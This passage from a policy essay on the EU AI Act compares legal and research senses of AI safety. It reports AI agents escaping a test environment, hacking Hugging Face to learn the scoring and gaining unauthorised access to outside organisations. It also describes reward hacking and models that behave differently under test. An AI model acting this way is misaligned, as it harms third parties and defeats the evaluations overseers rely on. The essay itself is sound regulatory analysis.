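The two systems nevertheless use the same definition of risk, and both expect providers to keep reducing it until what remains is acceptable. Both also require providers to keep technical records, monitor what happens after release and report serious incidents. Like the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of a hiring tool assesses its own product. But the hiring tool's provider must meet specific requirements on data, logging and human oversight, while Article 55 gives the model provider much more freedom to decide what mitigation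 is adequate.

### Signatories and enforcement

Kroet (2025) reported in August that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. In addition, xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that do not sign have the same duties under Article 55 but must show by other adequate means that they meet them.

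Only the AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply to new models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, the Office can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. The Commission can also impose fines, up to the same maximum as for breaches of the high-risk duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to the market and evaluate a model before release. However, a provider does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

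The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers at AI companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The chairs of the safety chapter had called for one a year earlier.

The first known enforcement step came within weeks. On 29 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, confirmed that the AI Office had sent requests for information to several developers of advanced models. At a summit in Dublin in October, she said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), links the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic to two incidents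 that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies. Formal investigations could open as early as that month, but none had been announced.

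Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and that OpenAI's model was still in internal testing. However, Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the Code have agreed to manage risks both before and after release. These points help the Commission much more if OpenAI later releases the same model in the EU than if it keeps the model internal.

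### Providers as judges of their own risks

The main objection to the Code is that it lets the company with the most to gain from a release decide how much risk is acceptable. A Huxiu commentary uses the OpenAI incident to argue that self-review cannot replace legal accountability. According to an investigation by safety experts cited in the commentary, OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications during tests in May but let training continue. If that account is right, OpenAI's internal process did not stop the work even though the company had the warning it needed.

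A signatory can also change its criteria. It must explain every revision of its framework and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art", but the Code does not expressly forbid it from raising a threshold that its next model is about to cross.

The European Commission argues that the Code reduces providers' administrative burden and gives them more legal certainty. The drafters argue that companies should be free to use better safety methods as they appear, because the best ways to make these models safe are still changing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time and could improve safety if enough companies adopted it. The day after publication, Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players* quoted the trade association CCIA Europe, which called the Code's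 burden "disproportionate".

The argument for flexibility is convincing for test methods, because nobody has an agreed measure of loss of control and a test written into the Code in 2025 could already be useless. It is a weaker reason to let each company choose its own limit, because a public authority could set minimum tiers and revise them as the science improves. Under the present rules, the AI Office can challenge a company's limit only after the company has set it, and it needs enough expertise to show that the company's reasoning is wrong.

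It is doubtful that the AI Office has that expertise. The chairs of the safety chapter praised its staff but wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus now entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's budgetary procedure.

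## How the legal sense differs from the one AI safety researchers use

Much of the Code's safety chapter, including its coverage of loss of control, comes from AI safety research. Researchers in that field have their own ideas about safety and disagree about them.

### What researchers mean by AI safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out an influential early agenda for the field. It covers accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design of a machine learning system, and illustrates their causes with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

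The designers of a cleaning robot may give it the wrong objective. If they reward it when it sees no mess, it might disable its camera. More training data would not help, because the robot already does what earns the reward. The designers may also know the right objective but be unable to check it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but people won't answer a question about every object, so it has to guess from a few answers. Even when the objective is right, the learning can go wrong. The robot might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

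Amodei and colleagues supported research on fairness, privacy and security but treated it as separate work. They also saw no need to discuss superintelligent machines, because existing methods already raised problems that researchers could study in experiments.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits the term "AI safety" to unintended harm. A model that follows a terrorist's instructions perfectly is therefore unsafe under the report's definition, while the narrower one seems to leave the problem to AI security.

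The harms that researchers study as safety problems have also changed. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted biased outputs among the harms that AI was already causing. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, partly because a United Nations panel and others would assess broader concerns. Their definition of safety still covers any harm, so the change is mainly in what they review.

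Harding and Kirk-Giannini write in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that many definitions of the field cover all harms from AI, but researchers often write and act as if only catastrophes counted. In 2024, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues described the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced AI could threaten human survival or permanently disempower people.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer the broad definition. They point out that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the content of its training text, and that most technical safety work studies existing models. They answer the objection that a broad field would neglect catastrophes by arguing that work on catastrophes would still get priority if it prevented the most harm. They suspect that it would not win that priority. Their answer assumes that people can compare the harms, which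 is difficult when one of them has never happened.

### Products, models and the sources of danger

Under the high-risk rules, the maker of a hiring tool assesses it as used for its intended purpose. A safety researcher would more often start with the model inside the tool and study what it can do and what it tends to do, regardless of the tool's stated purpose. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, so a badly aligned model may still be too weak to do much damage. The Act's systemic-risk rules also start from capabilities, so this contrast applies mainly to the rest of the Act.

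Product engineers mostly look for parts that fail and people who misuse the product. AI safety researchers also worry about a capable system that works as built but pursues the wrong goal, like the robot that disables its camera. The Act's wording can cover this risk. Article 9 applies to any reasonably foreseeable risk to the interests it protects, and Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a malfunction, which they define as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended.

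Product safety methods adapt less easily to machine learning. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, explain that engineers can divide conventional software into simple components, check each one and then check the combination. Machine learning systems are "more like the human body than an engine", and developers have to learn how they behave through intensive testing. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly says that software safety engineering relies on an explicitly programmed control structure.

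Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing before release could miss a dangerous capability. Brake testing doesn't have this problem, because a worn brake performs the same whether or not an inspector is present.

### Harms and the evidence for them

The Act treats discrimination and unlawful surveillance as harms alongside injury and death. Researchers who confine AI safety to catastrophes leave out most of the harms that motivated Annex III. However, Bengio and colleagues cover some harms that no single provider could prevent through engineering, such as job losses across the economy and a gradual loss of people's ability to think and decide for themselves. They call these "systemic risks", using the term differently from the Act to mean risks from the widespread use of AI.

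Lawyers and researchers define risk in the same way, but they often deal with very different probabilities. Suppose that a lift system has a 1% chance each year of killing one person, and that an advanced AI model has a 1-in-100-million chance each year of killing a million people:

Lift: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 expected deaths a year

Model: 0.00000001 × 1,000,000 = 0.01 expected deaths a year

The expected harm is the same, but accident records can inform only the estimate for the lift. If 1,000 buildings have the same system, about ten people will die each year, and investigators will soon learn both the rate and the cause. For the model, a century without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the risk is that low. Even if the true probability were 1 in 10,000 a year, or 100 expected deaths a year, there would be a 99% chance of no catastrophe in that century. Showing from experience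 alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly probability was no higher than 1 in 100 million would take roughly 300 million years without a catastrophe.

A common product safety tool could also rank these two risks differently. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a matrix that manufacturers use to combine a risk's severity level with its likelihood level. In their example, the highest severity level is serious injury, permanent impairment or death. One death and a million deaths therefore count as equally severe, and the risk from the model can rank lower because it is less likely. A manufacturer could add higher levels, but it would still have to estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened.

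For such risks, Bengio and colleagues rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. They describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Established product sectors have much less of this problem because they have better measurements. Pouget and Zuhdi give the example of HIV tests. The Commission has specified how many experiments to run on such a test, who should administer it and what thresholds the results must exceed. Nobody could yet write an equally precise specification for loss of control.

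### Before release and inside the company

Product law mostly takes effect when a product reaches the market. A prototype lift that fails in the factory may injure its testers, but workplace law protects them and no passengers are at risk. The AI Act follows the same pattern. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI systems and models before a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) also excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development.

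Many safety researchers worry about a model before it is sold, because a company may use a powerful model for its own work long before then. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Companies also use their models to help build the next ones, and some researchers fear that this could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results.

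It is unclear whether the Act covers such internal use. The case that it does is fairly strong for AI systems, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. That would cover a company that builds a hiring tool for its own recruiters. The question is harder for general-purpose models, because the Act covers them once they are on the market and excludes earlier research and prototyping.

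Pistillo's main argument for covering internal models relies on Recital 97. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent is usually a model connected to software tools, so using one could bring its model under the Act. Otherwise, Pistillo adds, the Act would apply to the less capable AI that companies use internally and exempt the most capable.

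The same recital also supports the opposite view, because it exempts a model from the duties if its provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could plausibly claim this exemption for an agent that sorts its internal documents, but less easily for one that helps train its next commercial model.

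The exclusion for scientific research would not necessarily cover that agent either. Pistillo compares it with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale scientific work under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave to study how it misbehaves, but not an agent that improves the next release. Pistillo concedes that scale is a doubtful test, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous but purely scientific.

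Even on the broad reading, the Act applies to internal use only if that use has some connection with the Union, such as staff in an EU office who work with the agent or its output. California's law expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, which avoids the basic uncertainty about whether internal use is covered.

### Three cases

A faulty AI-controlled brake on a lift is the easiest case for the law, because the brake is a high-risk safety component. Suppose the brake fails because all its training data came from warm buildings and its sensors give different readings in the cold. Amodei and colleagues would class this as an accident caused by a difference between training and use, and research on that problem could help prevent it. Researchers who care only about catastrophes would consider it a problem for lift engineers.

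However, those engineers have had little guidance on machine learning. Pouget and Zuhdi found in 2024 that the international standard on functional safety for software recommended against using AI in safety-critical systems, because AI's functions and components are hard to verify in detail.

A hiring tool that marks women down is also high-risk, but it is hard to decide how large a difference in scores is acceptable. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission could set limits, for instance by requiring further investigation if a job evaluation system's scores consistently differ by 20% between protected groups. The European standards bodies were reluctant to set such limits themselves because they felt they lacked the expertise and authority.

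Harding and Kirk-Giannini would call work on this tool AI safety, whereas Amodei and colleagues set fairness aside. Yet the tool's discrimination may have the same cause as their robot's failures, a badly chosen objective. A tool trained to predict whom managers hired in the past can achieve its objective perfectly and still discriminate.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

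Many safety researchers see this as a central case, because capable systems caused harm during testing while pursuing a goal their developer did not intend. The high-risk rules fit it poorly, because the agents were not part of a regulated product and a cybersecurity evaluation is not a use listed in Annex III.

The systemic-risk rules come closer to the researchers' sense of safety, since signatories of the Code must assess both cyber offence and loss of control. But the Act excludes testing before release, so it is unclear whether the law covers the case that worries these researchers most. The exception for real-world testing may not apply, because the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and nobody intended these agents to attack another company.

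### Whether product law suits AI

Some critics think product law was the wrong starting point for regulating general-purpose AI. Claire Boine and David Rolnick make this complaint in their 2025 article, *Why the AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI*. The problem is worse for agents, which plan and carry out chains of actions with software tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier legal studies that found several of the Act's assumptions hard to maintain, including that a system's risks stay the same and that each company has a fixed role.

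Nannini and colleagues nevertheless think providers can work with the Act. An agent meets the definition of an AI system, and its provider can find out which rules apply by listing the agent's actions, the data and systems it uses, and the people it affects. For example, a customer service agent that answers questions about orders is not high-risk, but it can become high-risk if a company uses it in credit decisions.

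This approach works well for an agent with a fixed purpose, but less well for a general office assistant that can both screen job applicants and write software. The duty to consider foreseeable misuse does not solve the problem, because it applies only to systems that are already high-risk. A customer that turns the assistant into a hiring tool takes on the provider's duties, often without control over the model.

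Nannini and colleagues also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. Keeping such an agent off the market is a reasonable result for a safety law, though critics could cite it as evidence of a bad fit. The more serious weakness is that the result depends on the agent's purpose. A coding agent can run programs and change other systems, but Nannini and colleagues do not list coding as a high-risk use, so these rules would not keep it off the market for the same drift.

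Other researchers want AI developers to learn more from the engineering tradition behind product law. Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss a 2023 proposal by Weidinger and colleagues for an approach to AI inspired by system safety engineering, in which engineers identify hazards, estimate how likely they are and reduce the overall risk. Article 9 makes much the same steps compulsory, although Weidinger and colleagues were not arguing for EU product law. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI laboratories still adopt most of their risk management voluntarily, and 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

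Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI agents. They also warn that companies could advertise their commitment to safety while ignoring important research outside engineering. The first objection is persuasive about measurement, because an engineer can calculate a brake's failure rate but has no comparable figure for an agent's goals. It is weaker against the discipline's organisational practices. A company can decide before a test which result would stop the work, and give someone the authority to stop it, without a theory of agents.

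The systemic-risk rules partly join the two senses. Nannini and colleagues describe them as the Act's treatment of frontier models, the highly capable models that much safety research focuses on. Bengio and colleagues observe that a few regulatory regimes have begun to turn voluntary risk management into legal requirements. The Code combines the researchers' concern about loss of control with product law's test of acceptable risk. As Pistillo notes, it also lists the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, even if no regulated product or listed use is involved.

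The combination still has gaps. It remains unclear whether the rules cover a model that its provider uses internally but never sells. The rules also do not normally apply to an agent built on a model below the capability threshold, even if its provider connects it to tools that make it dangerous.
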